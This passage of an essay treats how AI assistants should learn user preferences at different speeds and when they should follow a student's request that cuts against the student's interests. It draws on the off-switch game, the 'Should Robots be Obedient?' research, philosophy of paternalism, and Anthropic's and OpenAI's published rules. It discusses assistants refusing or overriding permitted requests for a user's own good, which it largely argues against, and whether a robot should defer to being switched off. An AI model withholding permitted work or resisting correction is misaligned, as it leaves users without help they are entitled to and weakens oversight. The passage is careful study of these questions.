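The economist John Muth reached this result in 1960. Milton Friedman had suggested that people forecast their income with a fading average of past income, and Muth asked how income would have to behave for that to be the best forecast. QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* explains that income would have to follow a random walk plus noise, as in the set-up above. Muth's forecast is the same for every future date. If the student's ambition drifts in this way, the best estimate for next year is the same as the best estimate for tomorrow, but less certain. Lang (1987), in *Herman Wold on Optimal Properties of Exponentially Weighed Forecasts*, points out that Wold's 1938 doctoral thesis already contained Muth's result as a special case.

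### Three speeds for one student

Suppose an assistant rates the importance of the certificate at 9 out of 10, and one evening's behaviour suggests 3. If λ is 0.0001, a typical movement between observations is a hundredth the size of a typical error. K is then about 0.01, so the estimate falls only to 8.94. Old evidence loses half its weight after about 69 observations, so about 69 such evenings would bring the estimate down to 6, halfway between 9 and 3.

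A taste might have a λ of 0.01, which makes K about 0.095. If the estimate of the student's liking for short answers is 9, an observation of 3 lowers it to 8.43. It takes about 7 such observations to bring the estimate down to 6.

For a request, λ might be 100, because what the student wants changes from one message to the next by far more than the uncertainty about what each message means. K is then about 0.99, and the same observation moves the estimate from 9 to 3.06. The estimate depends almost entirely on the latest request, and the one before it keeps a weight of about 1%.

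These values of λ are illustrations, but the first is plausible. The slow drift and heavy noise in the Dutch survey of values imply a λ of about 0.05 for a yearly survey, which makes K about 0.19. If equally noisy evidence arrived every day, λ would be close to 0.0001 and K close to 0.01, because so little can change overnight. The update speed therefore depends on how often evidence arrives as well as on the layer. The daily figure also assumes that each day's error is independent of the last, which wouldn't hold during a month of exam stress, for example, because the stress could skew every day's evidence in the same way.

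Using one speed for everything can be costly. With a fixed K, the mean squared error of the estimate settles at:

((1 − K)² q + K² r) / (K (2 − K))

The q term comes from lagging behind real changes, and the r term comes from following noise. The table gives the error as a multiple of the lowest error any K can achieve.

| | K = 0.01 | K = 0.095 | K = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durable interest (λ = 0.0001) | 1 | 5 | 99 |
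| Taste (λ = 0.01) | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Momentary request (λ = 100) | 5,000 | 460 | 1 |

An assistant that learns everything at the speed that suits tastes does tolerably on the certificate but very badly on requests. Nobody would build an assistant that averages requests in this way, so the more realistic danger is the top right corner, where the assistant judges the student's ambitions anew from each evening's activity.

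Learning should be slower when observations are noisy, because each one is a poor guide to what a person wants now, and faster when those wants really change, because old observations become somewhat outdated. When λ, the ratio of drift variance to noise variance, is small, the best update speed K is close to √λ. Quadrupling the noise variance therefore roughly halves K, and quadrupling the drift variance roughly doubles it.

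Noise and drift are easy to confuse, since both make observations more surprising. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, explain that the order of the observations can separate them, because drift makes neighbouring observations more alike and noise makes them less alike. If the student's weekly ratings of the certificate run 9, 8, 6, 5, 3, the ambition is probably fading. If they run 9, 3, 8, 5, 6, the same five numbers look much more like noise. A learner that underestimates noise will mistake it for change and learn too fast, which Piray and Daw suggest may happen to people with anxiety.

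Noise is a property of the evidence, so a single preference can need several update speeds. For the student's taste in jokes, a click might get a weight K of 0.095. If the student types "please stop joking", and the error variance r of that statement is a hundredth of that of a click, K = P / (P + r) rises to about 0.91. The assistant can then stop joking after one complaint without overreacting to clicks.

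Learning should also be faster at first for a new user. *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents* explains that in a Kalman filter, initial uncertainty determines how fast learning starts, and the ratio of drift to noise determines the rate it settles at. If that ratio, λ, is 0.01 and the first guess has four times the error variance of an observation, the first four observations get weights of 0.80, 0.45, 0.31 and 0.24, and later weights approach 0.095. Even a very stable interest can therefore be learned quickly in the first week.

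### Sudden changes

The formula assumes that preferences change in many small steps. But an illness or a new job can change them in a day, and with a steady K of 0.01, the estimate would take months to catch up.

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, give a method for such cases. It tracks the *run length*, the number of observations since the last sudden change. Since nobody knows this number for certain, the method keeps a probability for each possible value. It also needs a *hazard rate*, H, which is the chance of a change at any step. If changes come every 250 observations on average, H is 1/250. Each new observation then leads to the following calculation:

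1. For each possible run length, work out how probable the new observation is, using only the data since that run began.
2. Multiply this by the run's current probability and by 1 − H. The result is the weight for the run continuing.
3. Do the same with H instead of 1 − H, and add up the results across all runs. The sum is the weight for a change.
4. Divide every weight by the total, so that they become probabilities.
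5. Forecast the next observation by averaging the runs' forecasts according to those probabilities.

Suppose the student has practised on 90% of days for a long time and then misses four days in a row. For simplicity, this example allows only two explanations. Either nothing has changed, or the routine changed just before the first missed day and the new rate of practice is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. With H at 1/250, the probability of a change is about 2% after one missed day, 12% after two, 50% after three and 89% after four. The chance of practice on the fifth day is then about 25%, whereas an assistant with K fixed at 0.01 would still estimate 86%.

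Adams and MacKay applied the method to drilling measurements, share prices and coal-mining disasters, and it located abrupt shifts well. But they assume that the data before a change carry no information about the values after it, which may be suitable for layers of rock but is a poor assumption for people. Four missed days look the same whether the student has flu or has given up, and if it is flu, the old estimate is still the best forecast for next month. So an assistant should keep its earlier estimate after detecting a change. It could also ask the student what happened, since an answer like "I've been ill" is more informative than another week of missed sessions.

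A new job may also change the student's reason for learning the language without changing their taste for short answers. Change points therefore need to apply to particular preferences, because resetting all of them would discard much accurate knowledge.

### Preferences that depend on the situation

Some apparent changes are stable patterns, as with the student who takes finished essays on weekday evenings and outlines on Sunday mornings. If the two kinds of session alternate, an assistant with K near 1 predicts whatever the student chose last and is wrong every time. With K near 0, it ends up with even odds, just as a single fixed score does. No speed in between solves the problem, because the assistant is averaging two preferences that it should track separately. With one estimate for weekday evenings and another for Sunday mornings, it could learn both slowly and predict every choice.

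Separating contexts leaves less evidence for each estimate. It also requires deciding which differences matter. The time of day might matter only because the student is tired at night, in which case a free Tuesday would look like a Sunday.

Developers have mostly used broader divisions. According to MacRumors' *Anthropic Brings Automatic Memory to Claude Pro and Max Users* (2025), when Anthropic brought automatic memory to individual subscribers in October 2025, each project in Claude had its own memory, which kept work apart from personal chats. This separation stops a formal tone used at work from carrying over into a letter to a friend. It wouldn't separate the student's Tuesday conversations from the Sunday ones within one language project, and it could keep the examination date out of a conversation about booking a holiday.

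The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that preferences about tone and reasoning style are often stable across tasks, while preferences about topics vary more with context. But it is easy to overestimate how stable tone preferences are. For example, someone who enjoys jokes about grammar may not want any when asking about a medical result.

### Could one model learn all three layers?

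Someone who accepts all of this can still object to separate learning regimes, because a *hierarchical model* could learn its own update speeds. Statisticians routinely build these models, in which some quantities influence others and the model estimates them all together. A designer using one wouldn't have to divide preferences into layers and choose a speed for each.

Existing models already do part of this. *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* (Piray and Daw, 2020) extends the Kalman filter so that it learns how fast the world is changing. One rule corrects the estimate of the tracked quantity, and a second corrects the estimate of how quickly it changes. Piray and Daw's 2021 model also learns the amount of noise, so it updates faster when it infers drift and more slowly when it infers noise.

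To cover an assistant's user, a hierarchical model would need something like this at its core:

interest now = interest before + usually small change

taste now = taste before + usually small change

request now = effect of interests + effect of tastes + effect of circumstances + passing want

It would also need to allow for change points and describe how each source of evidence depends on each layer. For example, a practice score reflects skill and effort, while a request for an essay may reflect ambition, fatigue and a midnight deadline. For a new user, it would have to start from other people's data.

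Such a model can't work without the evidence thesis. If requests were the only evidence, a weakening interest and a series of tired evenings could produce exactly the same data, and no amount of computing would distinguish them. But a single system can store what each source is evidence for, so the thesis doesn't require separate systems.

A weaker form of the speed thesis still holds. The model would end up with different speeds for different preferences, as the error table implies it should, but those speeds need not follow the layers. A lifelong love of jazz might change more slowly than a two-year-old plan to work abroad, and the model could give each preference its own speed. I think the objection is right on this point. The layers are a reasonable first guess about speed when there is little data, but a designer should drop that guess where the data contradict it.

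The deference thesis is unaffected. Even if the model estimates perfectly that the student wants the certificate, wants to go to bed and will regret the essay by Friday, those estimates don't determine whether the assistant should write the essay. A designer could add a rule that weighs the layers against each other, but choosing the weights still means deciding how much to defer to each layer. Learning the weights from feedback doesn't avoid that decision, because someone has to choose between immediate and later ratings.

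### Where assistants keep what they learn

Present assistants don't use one hierarchical model. They keep information in several places, each of which changes in its own way.

Model weights, the numbers that training adjusts, mostly hold general knowledge. Some users' chats don't affect them, because OpenAI doesn't train on content from Team, Enterprise and Education customers by default, according to its *Your Year with ChatGPT*.

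Standing instructions, such as ChatGPT's custom instructions, are text the user writes once for the assistant to apply in every conversation. They don't change until the user edits them, and then the edit takes full effect.

OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes saved memories as details that the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, such as a name or a diet. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, but it doesn't retain every detail from them, so OpenAI recommends saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always remember. Deleting a chat may leave behind a memory created from it. To remove a fact, OpenAI tells users to delete the saved memory, the original chat and any other source that contains the fact, such as a file or the memory summary.

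That summary is a profile that ChatGPT compiles automatically. According to AI Toolbox, which checked OpenAI's help pages in September 2026, users can read and correct it, but it may omit details that the memory system can still use. Compiling memory in the background seems to have improved results. OpenAI's figure for how well answers followed users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

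Not everyone welcomes automatic revision. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user describes having used saved memories as a "lightweight configuration layer" and finding the change very disruptive. This is only one complaint, but it is reasonable, because the user had chosen an update speed of zero for some preferences and the new design removed that option.

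Claude now updates its memory during chats, whereas it used to summarise them after they ended. Anthropic says this memory is shared between chat and Cowork, the company's tool for carrying out longer tasks. Memory was optional when Pro and Max subscribers first got it in 2025, but Anthropic says it is now on by default for individual plans. Claude can also search old conversations when a user asks, as Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains, so a detail that never reached memory may still be recoverable.

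The current conversation changes with every message, but it can also include older information. According to AI Toolbox, a temporary chat in ChatGPT never adds to memory but can use existing memories unless the user chooses an unpersonalised chat before the first message.

| Place | What changes it | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Training by the developer, usually for everyone | General knowledge of what helps people |
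| Standing instructions | The user's own edits | Tastes the user is sure of |
| Saved memories | A request to remember, correct or delete something | Durable aims and fixed facts |
| Past chats and summaries | Automatic processing, or a search | Patterns that the user never stated |
| Current conversation | Every message | The momentary request |

How long a memory store keeps information is separate from how fast it revises it. A saved memory can last for years, yet one careless sentence may replace it. Research systems have the same property. *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents through Persistent Memory* (Westhäußer, Minker and Zepf, 2025) describes an assistant with four stores: the most recent messages in full, summaries that it writes after a few exchanges, a long-term memory and a profile of the user. The assistant adds to the long-term memory after every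 exchange, more often than it writes the summaries. "Long-term" refers only to how long the contents last, not to whether one observation should be able to change them.

### Three ways of updating memory

Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025), in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, come closest to using the formula. Their method, PAMU, scores each turn of a conversation for tone, emotion, length, density of information and formality. For each feature it keeps two averages. One covers only the last few turns. The other is a fading average with a constant update speed, like Muth's. PAMU combines them:

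estimate = a × recent average + (1 − a) × fading average

PAMU also divides the gap between the two averages by a measure of their variability. If the result passes a threshold, it treats this as a shift in preference. Software then turns the estimates into a plain instruction, such as to answer briefly and seriously, and adds it to the user's question.

Sun and colleagues added PAMU to four existing memory systems and tested them on questions about long conversations. On questions about time, with one 7-billion-parameter model, the best system's score for word overlap with the correct answers rose from 17.6 to 23.2 out of 100. But a profile averaged over the first five turns and never revised produced more than half of PAMU's improvement in three of the four systems, so much of the gain came from having any description of style. Some of it may also have come from answers whose length happened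 to suit a word-overlap score.

PAMU's evidence is also a problem. It measures length and density from the assistant's own answers, so if the assistant rambles, PAMU treats that as evidence that the user likes rambling. To demonstrate a shift, Sun and colleagues use the example of a user who asks for something funny, then needs a serious explanation of quantum computing. PAMU adapts at once, which is right for that request, but the user may want jokes again tomorrow. Because the shift was in the task, a system that recorded it as a new taste would be wrong.

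*TSUBASA* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) revises written notes and also trains the model on one user's history. The system first extracts short factual observations from a conversation and changes expressions like "yesterday" into calendar dates. A language model then compares each observation with the existing notes. It adds a note if the information is new, updates one if the observation adds detail, ignores the observation if it is trivial or repeated, and reconciles the two if they conflict. A reconciled note records the old preference, the new one, and the date of the change. Some earlier systems deleted the old preference, which also removed any sign of why it had changed.

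The model generates training questions and answers about the user. One copy of the model answers each question with the full conversation history in its context. A second copy receives only the question and learns to match the first copy's probabilities for each next word. This training stores information about the user in the second copy's weights.

On the same kind of long-conversation test, TSUBASA's best version scored 45.2 for word overlap, compared with 43.1 for the strongest earlier system. That version only accumulated observations, while the version that revised its notes scored 44.7. Revision helped with questions about time, where a language model acting as judge accepted 42% of answers instead of 34%, but it lowered scores on simple factual questions. Models of every size scored only about 12 to 15 when they used their weights alone, without notes. Weights therefore look like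 a poor place to keep the details of one person's life, even if a developer is willing to train a model for that person.

*TRANSMEM* (2026) stores a change in preference as something the assistant can look up. Its example is a person who prefers quick workouts alone, then joins a hiking group and comes to prefer long outings with others. The system sorts each message by topic and starts a new topic if none matches. If a message matches an existing topic and mentions familiar things, the system adds it to that topic. If it mentions mostly unfamiliar things, the system treats it as a possible change of preference.

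Candidates wait in a buffer until it is full, and then a language model compares them with stored facts, so one odd message can't rewrite a preference. This is a rough form of change-point detection that doesn't estimate how often changes happen. If the model finds a change, it records the old preference, the new one, the kind of change, the reason and the date. When the user later asks a question, the system finds relevant facts and follows the linked records of change for as long as they stay relevant.

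The system answered 69.3% of questions correctly on a multiple-choice test about users whose preferences change, compared with 64.4% for the best competing system, when using the larger of two models and shorter histories. With histories about four times as long, the figures were 64.7% and 61.6%. Removing the records of change lowered accuracy in every setting. With the longer histories, the system was no better than the best competing systems at naming a user's latest preference, but about five points better at applying preferences to a new situation. Knowing why someone changed seems to help more with predicting what else they will like than with identifying their current preference.

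None of the three methods estimates drift and noise separately for each preference, and none distinguishes a change in what someone wants for their life from a change in what they keep asking for. If the student requests finished essays on enough Tuesdays, TRANSMEM's buffer will fill, and the language model may record that the student has moved from practising to handing in ready-made work. That record would describe the student's behaviour accurately, but an assistant would be wrong to read it as a loss of interest in the certificate.

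## Deciding when to follow a request that cuts against a person's interests

Suppose an assistant avoids that mistake and correctly records that the student still wants the certificate. At eleven at night, the student asks for another finished essay. The assistant can't decide whether to write it from that record alone. If finished answers did learners no harm, it could go ahead.

### What finished answers do to learners

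Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this in a field experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. The experiment ran in about fifty ordinary mathematics classrooms in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Over four 90-minute sessions, the pupils reviewed about 15% of the term's curriculum.

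In each session, the pupils first worked through practice problems, one group with only the textbook and their notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a tutor built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that worked like ordinary ChatGPT and would give direct answers. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was instructed to protect learning by guiding pupils with hints. The researchers then tested the pupils alone, without the AI. The table shows results from the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, with the textbook group's scores set to 100.

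| Group | Practice | Later work without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 100 | 100 |
| GPT Base | 148 | 83 |
| GPT Tutor | 227 | Close to 100 |

Judging by practice scores alone, GPT Base looked like a success. Bastani and colleagues attribute the later drop to pupils trying to use the AI as a "crutch". The same tool can therefore help a pupil do well on tonight's exercise while damaging how well they learn the subject.

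GPT Tutor's hints largely removed the damage, so an assistant can help a learner without handing over the answer or refusing. But pupils who got the hints don't seem to have learned much more than those who used the textbook, even though practice scores more than doubled.

The experiment covered one subject at one school and used a model that is now old. It also assigned the tools to pupils, so it can't show which one they would have asked for at eleven at night. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, from April 2026, reports a similar effect, though. For the student, the 17% drop is best read as a warning about habitual use, since relying on AI for one essay on one bad evening will do much less harm.

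### Five possible responses

An assistant can do more than write the essay or refuse. The table lists its options, roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Response | What the student gets | What a misjudgement costs |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | The essay | Practice the student would have wanted |
| Comply and mention a concern | The essay and one line about the exam | The same practice, or a few wasted seconds |
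| Ask | A question about what the essay is for | A short delay |
| Offer an alternative | An outline and corrections, with the essay still available | A longer delay and some pressure |
| Decline | No essay | The help the student needed that evening |

The order is approximate. A question ranks after a one-line remark because it delays the answer, but many people would find a quick question less irritating than a remark that sounds parental.

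The assistant's place on this scale should also depend on how large the possible harm is and how easily the person can undo it. The student can make up a missed evening of practice on Sunday, but nobody can unsend an angry message to a former partner. Sharma and colleagues found people who bitterly regretted sending messages that an AI had drafted. An assistant therefore has more reason to slow someone down over the message than over the essay, even if both requests are equally rash.

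The decision also depends on how confident the assistant is that the request conflicts with the person's interests. It can be almost certain that copying an essay teaches very little grammar, but much less certain that the student still wants the certificate or that tonight's essay has anything to do with it. If the essay is for a compulsory course in another subject, most of the argument for practice disappears.

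A warning's usefulness depends on whether the person already knows about the problem. A one-sentence warning takes about five seconds to read. If getting a finished essay deprives the student of an hour of useful practice, the warning is worth including even if it changes the student's mind only once in 700 evenings. But this assumes the warning tells the student something new. By the tenth evening the student already knows it, and repeating it is nagging. Likewise, the man who has read the figures on salt and blood pressure doesn't need them repeated with every recipe.

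Other people's interests can justify declining a request when the person's own interests can't. If a student asks an assistant to write a school essay, for example, the assistant could decline because the school objects to cheating or because helping would be unfair to classmates who wrote their own. An assistant that declines for the school's sake should say so, because "I want you to learn" would be a misleading explanation.

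### When it pays to obey

Some researchers have tried to calculate when a machine should defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine a robot considering an action whose value to a person is U. The robot doesn't know U exactly. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce its plan and wait, so that the person can switch it off. Let π(U) be the probability that the person lets the action go ahead when its value is U. Then:

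gain from waiting = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

The first term is the average result of leaving the decision to the person, and the second is the best the robot can do alone. If the person always judges correctly, they stop the harmful actions and allow the good ones, so deferring to them is never worse than deciding alone. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm. But a robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn from the person, so deferring can only make the result worse if the person makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

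To apply this to the student, let writing the essay be worth 0, and let the action be to provide only an outline. The assistant estimates a 70% chance that the outline would be better for the student by 4 points, and a 30% chance that it would be worse by 6. If the assistant insists on the outline, the average result is:

0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1

If it offers the outline and lets the student choose, a student who always chooses correctly gets 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. If the student chooses wrongly with probability e in either case, the result is:

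2.8 × (1 − e) − 1.8 × e = 2.8 − 4.6e

This is more than 1 as long as e is below about 39%, so the student can choose wrongly more than a third of the time and still be better off deciding. But if the assistant is 95% sure that the outline is better, insisting is worth 3.5 and offering is worth 3.8 − 4.1e. Insisting then gives the better result if the student is wrong more than about 7% of the time.

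So the case for overriding a request depends heavily on the assistant's confidence, which is easy to get wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct, while an underconfident one will be ineffective.

If a student is so tired that they will choose the essay tonight whatever the circumstances, their answer carries no information about what is better for them. Leaving the choice to them is then always worth 0, and the calculation favours insisting on the outline. However, in the model, the person's decision is the only source of further information. A real assistant can ask why the student wants the essay, and the reason may be informative even when a yes or no isn't.

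Part of the original mathematics assumed that the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve and that people's errors follow a particular formula. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic. It solves the game for any pattern of beliefs and errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The essay example needs neither assumption, but its figures are invented, and an assistant's estimates might not be much more accurate.

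### How a wrong model removes the benefit

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and learns from them what the person values. The robot's *obedience* is how often it follows an order, and its *autonomy advantage* is how much more the person benefits, on average, from the robot's choices than they would have if it had followed every order.

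"Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that a robot with a correct model of the person never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and that it does better if the person sometimes gives bad orders. Eventually it follows only the orders that are the best choice. The less rational the person is, the more they eventually gain from this robot, but the gain comes more slowly because their orders are poorer evidence of what they value.

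This is a strong argument against pure obedience, but it depends entirely on the model being correct. Suppose that on ten evenings the student asks for a finished essay. Six are ordinary evenings, when an outline is worth 5 to the student and the essay only 2. The other four come before an early shift, when the student badly needs sleep, so the essay is worth 6 and the outline 1.

| Policy | Six ordinary evenings | Four evenings before a shift | Total |
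|---|---|---|---|
| Always write the essay | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Give the outline, except before a shift | 30 | 24 | 54 |
| Always give the outline | 30 | 4 | 34 |

An assistant with information about the shifts improves on obedience by 18 points. An assistant without it gives the outline every time and leaves the student 2 points worse off than obedience would. It still calculates a gain of 30 points, because it values every outline at 5 and every essay at 2. With only three shifts in the ten evenings, always giving the outline would beat obedience by 38 to 32, so the harm from the missing information depends on how often the student has a shift.

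Milli and colleagues found the same effect in simulations. When the robot's model left out things the person cared about, the robot disobeyed more than it should have, and the person could end up worse off than with a fully obedient robot. When the model included irrelevant things, the robot was more obedient and still did better than a fully obedient one. A designer who is unsure what to include should therefore include too many considerations rather than too few.

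They also propose a test for missing considerations. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether any set of values in its model would make each order the best choice. If often none would, the robot concludes that its model is incomplete and keeps obeying. Similarly, an assistant that considered only language practice would see no reason to give the student a finished essay. It should suspect that it is missing something about the student's evening before it suspects the student of poor judgement.

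A language model can connect "I have a shift at six" to the user's need for sleep, even if no designer listed sleep as a consideration. The more common problem is that nobody has given the model such a reason, or that its memory omits it, as Claude's does by default with health information.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. They treat obedience as a means of getting people more of what they value. Someone might also think the student is entitled to decide, even when the assistant would decide better.

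### The right to make one's own mistakes

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of that entitlement in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society may use force against competent adults only to prevent harm to others, not merely for their own good. He did allow reasoning, pleading and persuasion, which cover most of the ways an assistant can respond. Even declining isn't force, because the student can still write the essay or ask a different assistant.

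Mill's principle therefore rules out less here than it might seem to, but one of his arguments for it is more relevant. He thought even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, as when the student knows about the early shift and the assistant doesn't.

Refusing to help can be paternalistic. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued in 2000 that people act paternalistically when they substitute their own judgement for another person's on a matter that is properly that person's to decide. If you decline to help a friend put up shelves because you think they rely on other people too much, you haven't forced them to do anything, but you have taken it on yourself to manage their character. An assistant that withholds an essay purely for the student's own good is doing much the same. Shiffrin's objection doesn't apply if the assistant withholds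 the essay because handing it in would deceive the school.

In *Harm to Self* (1986), Feinberg, whose account of interests helped to define the layers, distinguished soft paternalism, which he accepted, from hard paternalism, which he rejected. Soft paternalism allows others to interfere with a dangerous choice only if it is substantially involuntary, or while they find out whether it is. Hard paternalism also allows them to interfere with informed, fully voluntary choices.

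Mill's bridge example illustrates soft paternalism. If someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, you may pull them back, because they don't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, you should warn them and let them cross if they still want to.

Asking the student a question fits soft paternalism well, since it briefly delays the answer to find out what the student is choosing. It is harder to decide whether tiredness makes the request involuntary. Feinberg thought a choice must be more fully voluntary when the possible harm is greater or harder to reverse. Being tired at eleven at night hardly disqualifies someone from deciding about homework, but it might be a reason to wait until morning before helping them move their savings into one company's shares.

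In *Against Autonomy* (2013), Sarah Conly defends hard paternalism. She argues that people predictably choose poor means to their own ends, and that governments may sometimes stop them, for instance by banning cigarettes. On this view, if giving learners finished essays reliably undermines their own goals, an assistant could have a reason to withhold them from everyone who is trying to learn. But Conly wants evidence that a ban does more good than harm across a population. An assistant deciding about one student usually has only a single conversation and a few notes, so it has little basis for applying her argument.

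Another way to defend intervention is to deny that it goes against the person's wishes. On this view, the student "really" wants to practise, and the request is a mistake caused by tiredness. In a 2016 paper on *preference purification*, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised similar reasoning in behavioural economists, who often treat inconsistent choices as errors and reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. They argued that this approach pictures a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives us no reason to believe this inner agent exists.

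Removing a person's mistakes doesn't necessarily reveal an underlying preference. Imagine a cafeteria customer who picks whichever of cake and fruit comes first on the counter. Even with complete information, unlimited powers of reasoning and perfect self-control, this customer wouldn't necessarily prefer the fruit. They might still feel drawn to whatever they saw first, without making any error of logic.

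The critique applies to the student who takes finished essays on weekday evenings and outlines on Sunday mornings. An assistant that calls the Sunday choice the true one has favoured the preference it approves of, rather than discovered this in the data. Kleinberg and colleagues made a similar choice when they counted only the reflective self's preferences in their model of online platforms.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that correcting people's mistakes doesn't require belief in an inner rational agent. If the student falsely believes that reading a finished essay prepares them for the exam as well as writing one, the assistant can correct that belief without any theory of the student's true self. I find this persuasive for mistakes of fact, but it doesn't help when the student fully understands the trade-off and wants to go to bed.

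Defenders of intervention can also point out that the student has explicitly said they want the certificate, so the assistant can mention that goal without inferring a hidden preference. This makes the critique much weaker against reminding the student of the goal, but it remains a serious objection to insisting on the outline, because the student made the request just as explicitly.

Sugden has proposed that economics should instead aim to give people more opportunity to get whatever they may turn out to want. An assistant that followed this standard would offer both the outline and the essay, so it wouldn't have to decide which preference is real. But the student may want to avoid having the essay so easily available, and some people ask in advance for such options to be removed.

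### Two published rulebooks

Developers can't wait for philosophers to agree, so Anthropic and OpenAI have published their own answers. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to pay attention to five things when it helps someone.

*Immediate desires* are what the person is asking for, interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options. *Final goals are* the purposes behind the request. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though it need not fix them. *Background desiderata* are unstated standards a response should meet, such as keeping to the programming language the person already uses. *Autonomy* is people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Attending to *wellbeing* means giving appropriate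 weight to a person's long-term flourishing.

The items on the list mostly match the three layers. Immediate desires are momentary requests, background desiderata include many tastes, and wellbeing covers durable interests. Final goals fall between momentary requests and durable interests, since the student may want to pass the exam or only to meet tonight's deadline. Autonomy limits what Claude should do with everything else on the list, and is not itself something for Claude to learn about the student.

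Askell and Carlsmith discuss a case similar to the student's when they write about reliance on Claude. They accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as when someone asks for code and doesn't want to learn to write it. They add that the situation is different if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities. A student preparing for a certificate has said that, so Claude has a reason to bring up the exam or offer an outline.

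Claude also has reasons to keep this brief, since the constitution criticises lecturing, needless warnings, condescension and unnecessary questions, and treats unhelpfulness as a real downside. The closest example to a student who insists is a user who wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude can voice its concerns but should then do as the user wishes. It shouldn't write a poor essay and present it as its best work. If Claude isn't helping fully, it has to say so.

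OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) relies more on rules about whose instructions count. It ranks them from highest to lowest authority: root rules, which nobody can override; OpenAI's system-level rules; developers' instructions; users' instructions; and guidelines, which a user can override even implicitly. Within that order, the assistant should consider users' long-term goals but must not pursue goals of its own that the instructions don't state or logically imply. For instance, it can advise someone who has fallen out with a colleague but must never message the colleague on its own initiative.

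OpenAI compares the assistant to a conscientious employee. If a conversation seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals, the assistant should mention this briefly and respectfully, then let the user decide once they understand the concern. The assistant should assume by default that the user's long-term goals include learning and self-improvement.

OpenAI illustrates the rule with a user who is fed up with work and wants a resignation letter for the next day. The user has said that saving for a home and keeping a stable income are priorities. In the approved answer, the assistant brings up those goals and suggests other options before drafting anything. OpenAI marks simply writing the letter as a violation.

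This example is more intrusive than the rule it illustrates, because the assistant holds back the resignation letter when the rule calls for a brief remark. This is surprising, since a draft does no damage until the user hands it in, and the assistant could provide both the letter and the warning. With an essay, the student loses the practice as soon as the assistant writes it, so if a pause is justified for the letter, it is justified here too. The assistant would probably mention the certificate, offer to work through an outline, and write the essay if the student still wanted it.

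The answer changes if a school provides the assistant. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a maths tutor that may only give hints, and a pupil tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The assistant keeps giving hints because the developer's instructions outrank the pupil's. This is close to the difference between GPT Base and GPT Tutor. The school has decided in advance which layer comes first, so the assistant doesn't have to work it out from one tired pupil's message.

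OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company prefers explicit levels of authority. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The same worry applies to a company's view of what is good for each user. But the assumption that users want to learn also reflects a view of what is good for people, even if users can override it.

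The text described here dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list later updates in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly about teenagers, false premises and clarity about what a model can do, and mention no change to the rules on long-term goals. The new principles for users aged 13 to 17 could matter if the student is a minor, since they call for guidance suited to the user's age. Both companies also say that their models don't always behave as the documents intend.

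| Situation | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| The student has mentioned the certificate | The wish to improve is a reason to encourage practice | Point out the conflict briefly |
| A user has never mentioned learning | Reliance is fine if the user would endorse it on reflection | Assume that the user's goals include learning |
| The student hears the concern and insists | Respect choices about the student's own life, while giving weight to wellbeing | Respect the student's decision |
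| A school's tutoring app allows only hints | Respect the school's reasonable product decision | Keep giving hints |

The two documents would usually lead to similar answers for this student. They differ more about a user who asks for an essay without mentioning learning. OpenAI's default gives the assistant a reason to bring up learning, while Askell and Carlsmith's example of the person who only wants working code suggests not doing so. The second approach seems better to me for an adult who gives no sign of studying, because the evidence that finished answers do harm comes from people who were trying to learn.

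The two companies' guidelines also differ in how much weight the assistant can give the school's objection. Anthropic's constitution generally puts ethical behavior ahead of helpfulness, so Claude could decline because the essay would deceive a teacher. OpenAI tells its assistant to refuse only when the chain of command requires it, and not to act as an enforcer of morality. Under that rule, the assistant would need a specific instruction or prohibition to refuse the student.

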